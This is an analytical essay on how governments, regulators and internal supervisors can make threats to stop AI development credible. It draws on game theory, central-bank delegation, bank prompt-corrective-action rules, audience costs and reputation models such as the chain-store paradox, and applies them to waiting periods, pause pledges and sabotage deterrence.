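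These dates are not forecasts. Gan chose the countries' values and the cost of monitoring for illustration, had no evidence for the values of survival and control, and took the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive defeat, although in Gan's own simulation a leader that stayed paused for the full 36 months would be overtaken and still reach the most advanced AI first. The direction of the result is more reliable than the dates. If computing power keeps growing, the same gap in capability leaves less and less time to respond.

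### Threatening to sabotage the rival

A state might instead try to stop the rival's project. It has no recognised authority to do so, but an effective threat of sabotage would reduce what it loses by stopping its own developer. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that such threats already restrain the great powers. A state that made a bid for AI dominance could expect its rivals to try to disable the project, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They named this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

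Threats to use the means most likely to stop a rival's project are the hardest to believe. Suppose a state sees a 20% chance that the project will cause it a loss of 1,000, which is an expected loss of 200. A missile strike would end the project but carries a 5% risk of a nuclear war that would cause a loss of 10,000, which is an expected loss of 500. The state therefore won't strike unless it thinks the chance of the loss from the project is above 50%. A cyberattack that causes the state a loss of 10 but reduces its expected loss from the project by 20 is worth carrying out. But it would delay the rival by only a few months, and the rival may accept the delay and continue.

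Timing also weakens the threat of sabotage. Nuclear retaliation follows an obvious attack, whereas sabotage has to come before the project succeeds. The attacker must know where the project is, how close it is to a dangerous capability, and whether copies of the model exist elsewhere. Without a clear moment to act, the attacker may keep deciding to wait another month.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommended that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build large data centres away from cities, and accept more transparency about their projects, all of which would help with some of this. Defenders of the idea can add that even a small chance of a strike might be enough to deter a rival. Their main answer to the cost objection is that doing nothing could be worse. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) quotes Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that states "cannot trust that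 rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". A state that feared for its survival might well accept a risk of nuclear war.

Patell and Guest find that experts differ widely on how likely such attacks are. A rival may doubt that AI can give any country lasting dominance, that the United States is close to achieving it, or that the United States would use it to destroy others. The rival may also expect to catch up later. Any of these views reduces the loss it expects if it doesn't attack, which makes its threat to attack less credible.

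The United States could add to these doubts by promising restraint, but Patell and Guest explain why others would find the promise hard to believe. The gains from dominance might far outweigh any damage to its reputation from breaking its word. Its leaders may also change, or want different things once they have the power. A state that gives up its project under threat of sabotage faces the same problem, because it has to trust that the state making the threat won't go on to win the race.

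### I stop if you stop

A conditional stop makes each side's restraint depend on the other's. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a version of this called "coordinated pausing". If a developer's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, the developer would pause and notify the others, which would also pause related work until it was safe to resume. A developer that reported a failure would then lose less ground to its rivals. Alaga and Schuett warned that competition law might forbid such an arrangement between companies. Amodei's plan for coordination among companies faces similar legal obstacles, which he says will require government support to overcome.

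The condition changes both the benefit and the loss from stopping for the government with the training run. Suppose the probability of harm falls from 20% to 2% if both countries stop. Stopping then reduces expected harm by 18, and since the government keeps its lead, its loss from stopping is 8 again. Stopping is therefore worthwhile, although it was not when the government would have stopped alone.

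But a conditional threat can be entirely credible and still fail to change what the developer at home does, because the developer also has to judge whether the condition will be met. A developer with the same critical probability as the one in the hospital case, 20%, will defy its government if it sees only a 10% chance that China will agree to stop, even if it is certain that the government would keep its side of a deal. The developer also gains from anything that makes an agreement less likely, such as doubts about whether China would comply.

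If each side waits for the other to stop, neither will. A leader could break the deadlock with a short pause that it extends only if the other side joins. On Gan's figures, a leader that paused alone for three months would still have nine months before the follower caught up. Such a pause falls between Amodei's position and Lifland's. Anthropic has already taken a smaller unilateral step by delaying a training run by six weeks, and Amodei proposes waiting periods before companies use a new model to improve its successors. Three months might be too short to convince China of anything, and the figures come from the AI Futures Project's scenario, so they don't independently support the project's case for going first.

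A conditional stop also requires much more verification than a unilateral one. An overseer that stops its own developer unilaterally only has to check that developer. For a conditional stop, it also needs evidence about work that a foreign government may want to hide. Released models are not enough evidence, because the most important progress may be internal. Under the AI Futures Project's proposed agreement, each country would declare its computing power, let inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and allow training only in audited facilities.

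Evidence of cheating has to arrive early enough to act on. In Gan's example, a country that begins cheating at month 12 overtakes the leader 8.6 months later. An inspection system that takes ten months to detect cheating would have been fast enough at the start of the pause, but is too slow by month 12. An agreement therefore needs to require faster detection over time, or set a date for both sides to resume before the required speed becomes impossible to achieve.

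Inspections can also expose secrets, and Gan notes that earlier arms control researchers thought this was why such agreements are rare. The model includes only the resources that monitoring uses, so it may underestimate the burden of inspections and overestimate how long the agreement would last.

It also assumes that every finding of cheating is correct. If inspectors had a 1% chance each month of wrongly reporting a breach, there would be a 21% chance of at least one false alarm within two years. A government that restarted at once would set off a race because of a mistake. It could send inspectors back to check first, but each week they took would leave it one week less to respond.

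## How an overseer can commit to stopping

In the hospital case, the regulator backs down because it would lose 8 by revoking the licence and only 3 by letting the breach stand. To make its threat credible, it has to change one of these losses before the developer chooses, or give the decision to someone whose losses are different. Any step strong enough to do this may also stop a project that was safe enough to continue, and an overseer that regrets the step will look for a way to undo it.

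### Giving the decision to someone else

Economists developed the case for delegation by studying central banks. A government wants people to expect low inflation, but once firms and workers have signed contracts on that basis, it could raise employment with a burst of inflation, so people doubt its promises. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that society can gain by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does. Such a banker keeps inflation lower but lets employment swing too much after a large shock, so the ideal banker gives inflation extra, but not unlimited, weight.

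Delegation has to last even when the government dislikes the result. In Rogoff's *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, Congress sincerely complains that the banker is keeping interest rates too high, but reappoints the banker because people will expect less inflation next year if they know the same banker will be in charge.

An overseer could likewise hand the decision to an inspector who counts only part of the cost of stopping. In the earlier example, a breach carries a 5% chance of a harm of 100, and the cost of stopping is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40. If developers believe the threat, only one in twenty of them commits a breach, and does so by accident.

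| Share of the cost of stopping that the inspector counts | Chance of a stop after a breach | Developer's choice | Overseer's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5% | breach | 4.69 |
| 50% | 25% | breach | 5.00 |
| 45% | 28% | comply | 0.26 |
| 25% | 50% | comply | 0.38 |
| 0% | 100% | comply | 1.00 |

An inspector who counts half the cost of stopping is slightly worse than one who counts all of it, because the extra stops are too few to deter anyone and cause more loss than they prevent. Developers start to comply once the inspector counts less than about 46% of the cost. An inspector who ignores the cost stops every breach, as under the firm rule, and the average loss is nearly four times as high as with an inspector who counts 45%.

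McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, objected that a contract between a government and its central bank only relocates the temptation to inflate. In the hospital case, suppose an inspector revokes the licence. The minister still loses 8 if the revocation stands and 3 if it doesn't, so the minister gains 5 by overruling the inspector. If the minister would lose less than 5 from the delay, legal fees and embarrassment of overruling, the developer can ignore the inspector.

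Delegation therefore works only if taking the power back is slow or leaves the overseer worse off. Driffill and Rotondi's *Delegation of Monetary Policy* answers McCallum with a model in which the government is worse off if it sacks its central banker. In that model, some economies can sustain zero inflation only with delegation. Rogoff similarly argued that a charter Congress can revoke is still useful if revoking it takes long enough. If removing the inspector takes four months and the hospitals need three to rebuild their old procedures, the minister gains little by removing the inspector.

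Rogoff also observed that the delay depends on disagreement among legislators. If they all wanted to reverse the central bank's decision, nobody would use the rules that let a minority stall. A stop that hurts almost everyone may therefore be the easiest to reverse, while one that benefits a rival company or a patients' group will have defenders.

In the United States, taking power back from an agency became easier in June 2026. The Supreme Court held that Congress may not limit the president to removing Federal Trade Commission members "for cause", overruling the 1935 precedent that had allowed such limits (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). The Federal Reserve kept its independence, at least for now. Lisa Cook, one of its governors, can stay in her job until the lower courts resolve her case (Michigan Public, *Supreme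 Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). If a new AI regulator were built like the Federal Trade Commission, a developer would have good reason to appeal to the White House, because the president could remove the regulator's members.

Delegation can also be private. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a supervisor inside each AI laboratory who could block certain training runs and releases. The supervisor would not report to the chief executive and would be paid from a fund to which all the laboratories contribute. To test this independence, they ask who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension. They also admit that a laboratory that would lose years of work by stopping could withdraw from the contract, restructure, or move the work abroad. They therefore want investors, insurers and cloud providers to make supervision a condition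 of doing business, which would give laboratories more to lose by withdrawing.

### Bank rules that force a regulator to act

An automatic trigger lets the overseer decide in advance, so that in principle it has nothing left to decide when the moment comes. US banking law has worked partly this way since 1991. *Bank Supervision*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of the 72 cases of troubled banks it reviewed. Banks were more likely to improve when regulators used the strongest measures available. GAO recommended a system of tripwires, and Congress enacted one, known as prompt corrective action, after the bank failures of the 1980s.

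The law sorts banks by several measures of capital, which is roughly the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. In simplified form:

| Category | Threshold | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | Capital of at least 10% of risk-weighted assets | None |
| Adequately capitalised | At least 8% | Limits on some kinds of deposit |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | The bank must submit a plan to restore capital and limit its growth |
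| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Regulators must take stronger steps, such as making it raise capital or merge |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | The regulator must put it into receivership or conservatorship within 90 days, unless it can justify another course |

PCBB's *Enforcement Actions, Part II* (2011) explains that regulators can treat a bank more harshly than its category requires, for instance by moving a well-capitalised bank down a category. The law gives them much less room to be lenient.

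The triggers worked badly in the crisis that began in 2007. By June 2011 more than 300 insured institutions had failed, at an estimated cost of almost $60 billion to the fund that protects depositors, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011). The law was meant to keep such losses low. Losses might have been higher without it, but the triggers clearly came too late. A bank can report healthy capital until it recognises the losses on its loans. American Banker's *GAO Becomes Bank Ally in Claiming Regulators Too Focused on Capital Levels* reports GAO's conclusion that capital lags behind other signs of trouble, and that relying on it did little to save banks or contain the cost. GAO's earlier review had found that problems with assets, earnings or management were the main causes of capital shortages.

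A reluctant regulator can also interfere with the measurement. In 2008 the US Treasury's inspector general found that a regulator had let IndyMac, a California mortgage lender, count $18 million of new capital as if it had arrived in the previous quarter. This kept IndyMac in the top capital category about two months before it failed. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue more generally that rules move discretion into defining, measuring and verifying the trigger. An overseer that wants to bind itself should therefore let someone else measure the trigger.

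A trigger rule for AI might require a pause whenever a model fails a test for a dangerous capability. Suppose that 5 models in 100 are dangerous, and that the test catches 90% of those but also fails 10% of the safe ones. On average, the rule would stop 4.5 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones, so about two-thirds of the stops would be mistaken. If the rule also required failure on a second, independent and equally accurate test, it would stop about 4 dangerous models and only 1 safe one. Because the second test takes time, the rule could require a short pause after the first failure and a long one after the second. It would also need to specify who runs the second test and by when, or the short pause might last longer than intended.

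### Waiting without evidence of danger

Anthropic's new waiting period applies regardless of test results. For the first 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", the company will not use it in research on making future models more capable. Safety and security researchers can still use it, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter post *AI*. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) attributes Anthropic's shorter wait to commercial pressure and reports that the company may lengthen it over time.

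Because the two-week wait starts automatically, nobody at the company has to prove that a model is dangerous or persuade a colleague who has a deadline. It will mostly delay the use of models that were safe enough, but each unnecessary delay only means two more weeks of using an older model for research. But the wait also ends automatically, so if researchers find something worrying on day 13, someone has to decide to extend it and face the full consequences of stopping. A rule that continued the wait until an outside evaluator ended it would be a much stronger commitment.

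Anthropic can easily drop its voluntary rule. Parekh notes that Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments. Under such a rule, the company also decides which models count as advancing the frontier. A law would be harder to undo, and rivals would have to wait too, so each company would lose less ground by complying.

The waits would delay superintelligence less than it might appear. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested them in the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, because research continued with the best AI model already in use, which was only slightly behind. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumed six more generations of models and no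 progress during each wait, and still got a delay of only 84 days from 14-day waits. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in fog near the Grand Canyon, but changed the 50 to 85 after reading the details.

These estimates concern the delay, which is only one purpose of the 14-day wait. Amodei also wants to prevent a new model from immediately speeding up work on the next one. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he regards the 14 days as a small first step. Waiting might make it easier to adopt a longer wait required by law, but a company's willingness to wait 14 days is weak evidence that it would wait 90.

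### A ceiling and a deadline

A risk ceiling requires the developer to slow down or stop whenever the monthly risk of a catastrophe would exceed a stated limit. A regulator worried about foreign rivals may also want to promise that no stage of development will arrive more than, say, a year late. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out when a regulator can keep to both the ceiling and the deadline.

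In the model, safety research reduces the danger of every later model, but nobody knows how productive that research is. Let h be the monthly danger of operating the final model without any safety research, c the ceiling, and r the fastest rate at which research could reduce the logarithm of the danger if it were as productive as a reference estimate. If its true productivity is a times that estimate, getting under the ceiling takes at least

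ln(h/c)/(ar) months.

In Gan's scenario, the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so the danger has to halve almost six times. With all the company's computing power devoted to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the whole reduction takes at least 17.2 months. Development would take 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows 12 more, for a total of 30 months. Whatever rule it uses, the regulator can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 17.2/30, or about 57%, as productive as estimated.

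Gan finds a rule that works at 69% of the estimate. The company spends a year on safety research alone, then repeats the development it would have done at full speed. By then it has four times as many chips, so this development takes an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and the rest can go to safety research. Customers get no service until month 30, and the lost service is worth 13% of the five-year total. Gan leaves open whether any rule works between 57% and 69%.

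If productivity turns out to be half the estimate, the regulator has to break its promise on either the ceiling or the deadline, and a developer that can guess which one will plan accordingly. If a rival is close behind, the developer will probably expect the regulator to abandon the ceiling. The regulator could keep the ceiling credible by announcing in advance that it would extend the deadline first, but then it must be prepared for a long delay. In Gan's simulations, the ceiling delays development by 25 months at half the estimated productivity and by 52 months at a quarter.

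Gan also tests a much longer version of Amodei's wait, in which researchers may use only the models of 21 months earlier. If safety research achieved nothing in the extra time, this rule would raise the probability of a catastrophe by about 17 percentage points, because it slows development most when the models already in operation are most dangerous. Under other assumptions about safety research, the same kind of rule lowers the probability by as much as 36 points. So a wait needs productive safety research as well as compliance to reduce the risk.

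All the figures depend on the AI Futures Project's judgments, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The model also assumes that the developer obeys the rule and that outsiders can measure the monthly danger, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Even if the ceiling holds, the total risk over 30 months could reach 77% at the scenario's limit of about 5% a month for three companies together. The simulated total under the rule that works at 69% is only 8%, however.

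### Pledges made in public

An overseer can also try to make backing down more damaging to itself by announcing publicly what it will do. Political scientists call the penalty for backing down from a public threat an audience cost. In James Fearon's 1994 article, two states in a crisis choose at each moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down suffers a penalty at home that grows as the public confrontation continues. Once the crisis has begun, the side that can generate larger audience costs is less likely to back down, whatever the balance of military power.

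In the hospital case, the regulator will revoke the licence only if a pledge adds more than 5 to its loss from backing down. Suppose the pledge adds 6, so that the regulator loses 8 by revoking and 9 by backing down. If the breach then proves harmless, the regulator loses only the 6 for the broken pledge by backing down, so it can still relent. If the pledge added 9, the regulator would revoke the licence even then. The strongest pledge is therefore not the best one if the overseer may later learn that its judgment was wrong.

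Michael Tomz looked for audience costs in a survey experiment published in 2007. More than a thousand American adults read about a country that was invading its neighbour. In one version, the US president stayed out. In another, the president threatened to send troops and then didn't. About half the respondents disapproved of the president who made the empty threat, compared with a third for the one who stayed out, a gap of 16 percentage points. The penalty grew when the president escalated further before backing down, and it seemed to come mainly from concern for the reputation of the country and its leader.

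Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard looked for the same effect in real crises since 1945 and in 2011 reported finding hardly any. Leaders usually avoid threats that leave them no way out, and the public cares more about the policy than about whether leaders keep their word. These results are compatible with Tomz's, because leaders who expect a penalty have reason to avoid clear threats. But the results suggest that an overseer can't count on the public to enforce a pledge. Patients who want the hospital model to keep running are unlikely to punish a minister for breaking a promise to switch it off.

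An overseer can also justify backing down from a threat to stop a project. In a 2012 survey experiment, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that respondents punished a president less for backing down if he said that new information had changed the decision. Such an explanation lets the overseer avoid a mistaken stop, but it also gives the overseer an excuse that the developer can foresee.

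### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known pledge of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures its models need as they become more capable. In the first version, published in September 2023, the company committed to pause training or delay release if its models became too capable for the safety measures it had in place. It dropped that unilateral promise in Version 3, published in February 2026. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the industry, and Anthropic promised regular risk reports and a public safety roadmap. The company would still consider delaying development, but mainly when it had a significant lead over its rivals.

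Anthropic gave three main reasons. Test results had become too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Governments had not taken up the issue as quickly as the company had hoped. And one company alone might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards in the old policy, such as protecting a model from the most capable state hackers. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it wouldn't help anyone for the company to stop training while competitors moved ahead quickly.

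Critics answered that the pledge had been valuable because it would apply when stopping was inconvenient. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worried that without clear thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment causing alarm. Other critics thought the pledge had done harm from the start by drawing researchers towards conditional rules and away from campaigning for laws that would slow AI directly. Defenders replied that direct slowdowns had won even less political support, and that the practice of testing for dangers and adding safeguards to match had influenced companies and legislation.

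Both Anthropic's reasons and its critics' complaint fit the theory. The pledge applied regardless of what rivals did, but a pause hurts a company much more when rivals continue, so the temptation to abandon the pledge grew as the race became closer. Anthropic also wrote the policy, judged whether its own models met the conditions, and could amend the text. It changed the pledge before the pledge had ever forced a pause, so it faced a smaller penalty for revising the policy than it would have for openly defying it.

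Anthropic evidently withstood the penalty for dropping its pledge. Nine months later it made what The Straits Times calls a record-breaking stock market debut, though investors are not the audience most likely to object. Even without the pledge, Anthropic has recently made smaller stops, pausing general releases of new frontier models and delaying a training run. It can end both when it chooses, whereas the original pledge would in theory have required it to wait until the safeguards were ready.

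### Several signatures to lift a stop

An overseer could make a stop harder to reverse by requiring several parties to agree before it ends. The economists Patrick Bolton and David Scharfstein studied a similar arrangement in a 1996 article about how many creditors a company should have. A manager who could repay a loan might default on purpose and then bargain for easier terms. If several creditors have to agree, bargaining is harder and a deliberate default is less attractive. But some managers default because they can't pay, and then the harder bargaining wastes value that a quick deal would have saved.

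Suppose each party whose signature is needed to restore the hospital developer's licence has an independent 90% chance of agreeing. With one party, the revocation has a 10% chance of lasting. With three, the chance is 27%, which is above the developer's critical probability of 20%, so the developer complies even though each party is likely to give in. With five, the chance is 41%.

The calculation holds only if the parties decide independently. Three ministries that use the same model, or three board members who own the same shares, may all give way at the same time. One party might also demand a favour in exchange for its signature. And the government may be able to change the rule that requires the signatures, although that takes time.

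A mistaken stop would also be hard to end. By Bolton and Scharfstein's reasoning, the overseer should require more signatures to end a stop where most breaches are deliberate and fewer where many are accidental. It could require only one signature if an independent test finds that the project is safe, and all of them if the developer simply asks for leniency.

Starting a stop should take fewer people than lifting one. If three parties have to agree before a stop begins, and each independently has a 50% chance of agreeing, the developer faces a stop only one time in eight. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to rocket launches, where a "no-go" from any one station is enough to hold the launch. They also suggest a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend. The time limit reduces the damage from a mistaken stop, but it weakens the commitment, because the project resumes if the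 body can't agree.

### Making a stop cheaper

An overseer can reduce the cost of stopping by preparing for it, which makes its threat more like a warning. For an AI system used in hospitals, this might mean keeping an older or rival model ready as a fallback, or testing whether the hospitals can return to the previous version of the current model.

In the inspector example, preparations that cut every possible cost of stopping to 45% of its old level would have the same effect on the developer as an inspector who counted only 45% of the cost. The overseer's average loss would be 0.22 instead of 0.26, before the expense of the preparations. That is a small improvement, but the overseer would never have to stop a project when stopping cost more than the expected harm, and a minister would have less reason to overrule the overseer.

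Partial preparation may achieve little. If the hospital regulator prepared enough to lose 4 instead of 8 from revocation, it would still prefer to back down and lose 3. But smaller improvements can help when the developer is unsure of the regulator's losses.

Bank regulation offers a model for this kind of planning. Since 2010, US law has required the largest banks to write resolution plans, often called living wills, for failing without bringing down the financial system. In 2016 the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation rejected the plans of five large banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America, as not credible, and ordered them to fix the problems. An AI developer's plan could list the critical services that use each model, what each service would switch to, how long the switch would take, and who would pay for it. The developer should also check that the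 fallback doesn't share the fault that might cause the stop.

Preparations for stopping become less reliable if nobody uses them. A hospital saves money by no longer practicing the old procedures, but its staff then forget them, and a fallback model may stop working with newer software. When the overseer loses little by stopping, it may also stop safe projects more often, though each mistake does less damage.

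Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a stop authority nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". They want each laboratory to show that it has used its stop authority or tested it under independent observation, or to admit that it has done neither. They warn against treating the number of stops as a score, because frequent stops can mean either a vigilant supervisor or poor control earlier in the process. They consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge more informative.

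A drill can expose practical faults, such as a missing password or a ward that can't work without the model, and it replaces guesses about how costly stopping would be with evidence. Showing that a procedure is reliable takes many drills, because even ten successes in a row are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure rate as high as about 26%. Drills held on quiet Sundays also provide little evidence of how well the procedure would work on a Monday in flu season.

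Willingness to stop the model is harder to test, because an official who orders a two-hour drill knows that the model will soon be back. The ministry could learn more by letting an outside body choose the date and keep the drill's length secret from officials. But the drill would have to exclude wards where losing the model could endanger patients, and those wards are the most likely to make the minister back down in a real dispute.

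## Stopping once in order to be believed later

A drill can't show whether a minister would keep the model off in a real dispute. A real stop is much better evidence, and an overseer might accept the loss from one so that later developers comply. In the hospital case, the regulator loses 5 more by revoking the licence than by backing down. It gains 3 each time a later developer complies instead of committing a breach that the regulator would tolerate. If one revocation persuaded two later developers to comply, the regulator would gain 6, which is more than the 5 it lost.

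### The chain-store paradox

In 1978 Selten, who had devised the test for empty threats, published an argument that carrying out a costly threat can't make later threats believable. He imagined a company with shops in 20 towns and one possible competitor in each. The competitors decide in turn whether to open a shop. If one does, the company can share the market or start a price war that hurts both. Sharing is more profitable in any single town, but it seems obvious that the company should fight the first few competitors to scare off the rest.

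Suppose instead that a regulator faces 20 developers in turn, each of which sees what happened to the ones before it. When the 20th commits a breach, the regulator has no later developers to deter, so it backs down. Revoking the 19th developer's licence would not change what the 20th does, so the regulator has no reason to revoke it. The 19th developer can work this out, so it breaches too. The same reasoning applies to the 18th and so on back to the first. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) points out that even if the regulator had somehow stopped every project so far, the next developer would still expect it to back down.

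Selten called this a paradox because he accepted the logic but would still fight in the company's place, and he said he had met nobody who would do otherwise.

The argument requires a last case that everyone can foresee. Milgrom and Roberts show that with an endless series of possible competitors, a credible threat to fight is easy to construct, although many other outcomes are also possible. Few AI overseers know which case will be their last, so the paradox is weaker for them. More surprisingly, a threat can work even when everyone knows which case is the last.

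### A one per cent doubt

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) still assumes that everyone knows which case is last, but makes the other players unsure what type of player they face. With stop authority, developers might see a small chance that the overseer is a firm type, which prefers to stop a project after any breach, perhaps because it depends on the model less than anyone thinks or because its officials enjoy being tough. An ordinary overseer, which would rather tolerate each breach, can then gain by acting like a firm one. Kreps and Wilson credit Rosenthal with first seeing that this kind of uncertainty could resolve the paradox.

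In their model, a developer gets 0 by complying, b from a breach that the overseer tolerates, and b − 1 from a breach that ends in a stop, where b is between 0 and 1. If the probability of a stop is q, the developer gets b − q on average by breaching, so b is the developer's critical probability. An ordinary overseer gets 0 by tolerating a breach, −1 by stopping the project, and a if the developer complies, where a is greater than 1.

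Let p be the developers' current belief that the overseer is firm, and n the number of cases left, including the present one. In equilibrium, a developer complies if p is above bⁿ and breaches if p is below it. The belief then changes as follows:

- If the developer complies, p stays the same, because the overseer has done nothing.
- If the overseer tolerates a breach, p falls to 0 for good, because a firm overseer would never have done that.
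- If the overseer stops the project, p rises to bⁿ⁻¹, or stays where it was if it was already higher.

The table assumes b = 0.5 and an initial belief of 1%. Developers comply until the first breach. From then on, the overseer faces a breach in every case and stops the project each time.

| Cases left | Belief that the overseer is firm | Chance that a breach leads to a stop | Developer's choice |
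|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 1% | 100% | comply |
| 7 | 1% | 64% | comply |
| 6 | 1% | 32% | breach |
| 5 | 3.1% | 50% | either |
| 4 | 6.25% | 50% | either |
| 3 | 12.5% | 50% | either |
| 2 | 25% | 50% | either |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | either |

In a series of 100 cases, the first 94 developers comply. Breaches begin when six cases are left, because 0.5⁶ (1.6%) is above the 1% belief, while 0.5⁷ (0.8%) is below it.

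When many cases remain, developers comply because even an ordinary overseer would stop them if they breached. Stopping a project would cost the overseer 1, but tolerating the breach would lead every later developer to breach as well. The developers foresee this, so the overseer never has to stop any of these projects.

An early stop would not raise the belief that the overseer is firm, because a firm overseer and an ordinary one would both stop the project. The belief would stay at 1%, whereas failing to stop would reduce it to 0. With six cases left, an ordinary overseer stops a breach only about 31% of the time, so a stop is evidence of firmness and triples the belief to about 3.1%. Each further stop doubles it. But if the developer with five cases left happens to comply, the belief stays at 3.1%, which is less than the 6.25% needed to deter the next developer, so that developer breaches.

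The size of the initial doubt matters little. If developers think there is only a one in a thousand chance that the overseer is firm, breaches begin with nine cases left instead of six. The developer's payoffs matter much more. At b = 0.2, a 1% belief deters breaches as long as at least three cases remain, but at b = 0.9, at least 44 must remain. Reputation therefore works best against developers that would lose a lot from a stop and gain little from a breach.

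Milgrom and Roberts find the same pattern under a different assumption, that the other players suspect the incumbent may be following a simple rule, either always to fight or always to share. As these suspicions approach zero, the prospect of a fight can still deter, but the probability that one occurs falls to zero. This is another reason why the authority to stop a project may be strong even if nobody has seen it used.

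Kreps and Wilson report Milgrom's observation that the threat can work even if every developer knows the overseer would rather tolerate a breach than stop a project, as long as each is unsure whether the others know. A developer that considers a breach then expects the overseer to stop its project in order to deter the others. A minister who tells parliament that the hospitals can't manage without the model loses this protection, because every developer then knows that the others have heard it too.

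### A handful of developers and very large stakes

An overseer gains more from a reputation that it will use often. Tingley and Walter accordingly predict that people will invest more in reputation, and infer more from the past, when they expect many repetitions. Only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models, but each releases new models often, so a regulator could face dozens of cases within a few years. In Kreps and Wilson's basic model, it makes no difference whether such cases come from many developers or repeatedly from one.

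But a developer that faces the same overseer repeatedly also has a reputation to protect. In Kreps and Wilson's second model, the overseer is also unsure about the developer, which might be a type that would breach even if it were certain to be stopped. An ordinary developer can then gain by imitating that type. Each side holds out in the hope that the other will give in first, and both lose in the meantime. An AI company that wanted looser rules might accept several expensive pauses to show that pausing it achieves nothing.

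Unequal stakes are probably a bigger problem, because the model assumes that every case is the same size. Suppose an overseer loses 1 by stopping a small developer and 50 by stopping the largest one, and gains 3 from each later developer that complies. Stopping the small developer is worthwhile if it deters one breach, but stopping the largest is worthwhile only if it deters 17. Developers can work this out too, so the largest one may learn very little about its own chances of being stopped from a record of stopping small companies.

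The history of the American sugar industry supports this worry. In *Predation and its rate of return*, Genesove and Mullin compare prices with costs to show that the American Sugar Refining Company, which dominated the industry between 1887 and 1914, waged predatory price wars after two major episodes of entry. The wars' clearest effect was to let the company buy up entrants and small rivals more cheaply. They also strengthened its reputation as a willing predator, although it fought only when fighting was relatively cheap.

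Other developers must also be able to see the stop. A government order is usually public, but a board can delay a model without telling anyone outside the company. A private delay may convince the company's own engineers that the board will act on its threats, but it doesn't make threats from another company's board or a regulator more believable.

Developers must also agree on what the stop means. Kreps and Wilson's model has other equilibria, in which developers treat a stop as a sign of weakness and toleration as a sign of strength, but they ruled these out as implausible. It is more plausible that some developers would blame a stop on a political quarrel or a minister's personal dislike of one company. A developer on good terms with the minister would then see no reason to change its plans.

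Finally, the official who bears the loss from a stop must stay in office long enough to benefit from it. Suppose that after each case, the head of the hospital regulator remains in office for the next one with probability s, and cares only about cases during that time. Even if one revocation deterred every later breach, the expected gain would be 3s/(1 − s), which exceeds the loss of 5 only if s is above 62.5%. A fixed term also creates a known last case. An official who decides two cases a year and has three years left has six cases remaining, which is already the point in the table where breaches begin. An agency's reputation can survive a change of leadership, but only if developers believe that the new head will act in the same way.

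### Reputation in the laboratory

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, tested the theory with a lending game. A borrower met eight lenders in turn, each of whom knew what had happened before. A lender earned 40 if the borrower repaid a loan, lost 100 if the borrower defaulted, and earned 10 by not lending. The usual borrower earned 150 by defaulting, 60 by repaying and 10 without a loan. In some versions, the experimenters gave a known share of borrowers, 10% or 33%, payoffs that made them prefer to repay. The usual borrower is like an ordinary overseer, which does better today by giving in but may accept a worse result to influence the people it meets later.

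After many repetitions of the eight-period game, people played roughly as predicted. Lenders lent in the early periods and seldom in the last two, while borrowers repaid in the early periods and usually defaulted at the end. But borrowers repaid more often, and until later, than the theory predicted. Camerer and Weigelt could explain this by assuming that lenders privately believed a further 17% of borrowers would prefer to repay. Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, notes that much the same figure fitted a version with no such borrowers, but that the estimate used data from only one period. Schmidt's reanalysis used all the periods and found no adjustment of this kind that was consistent across the experiments.

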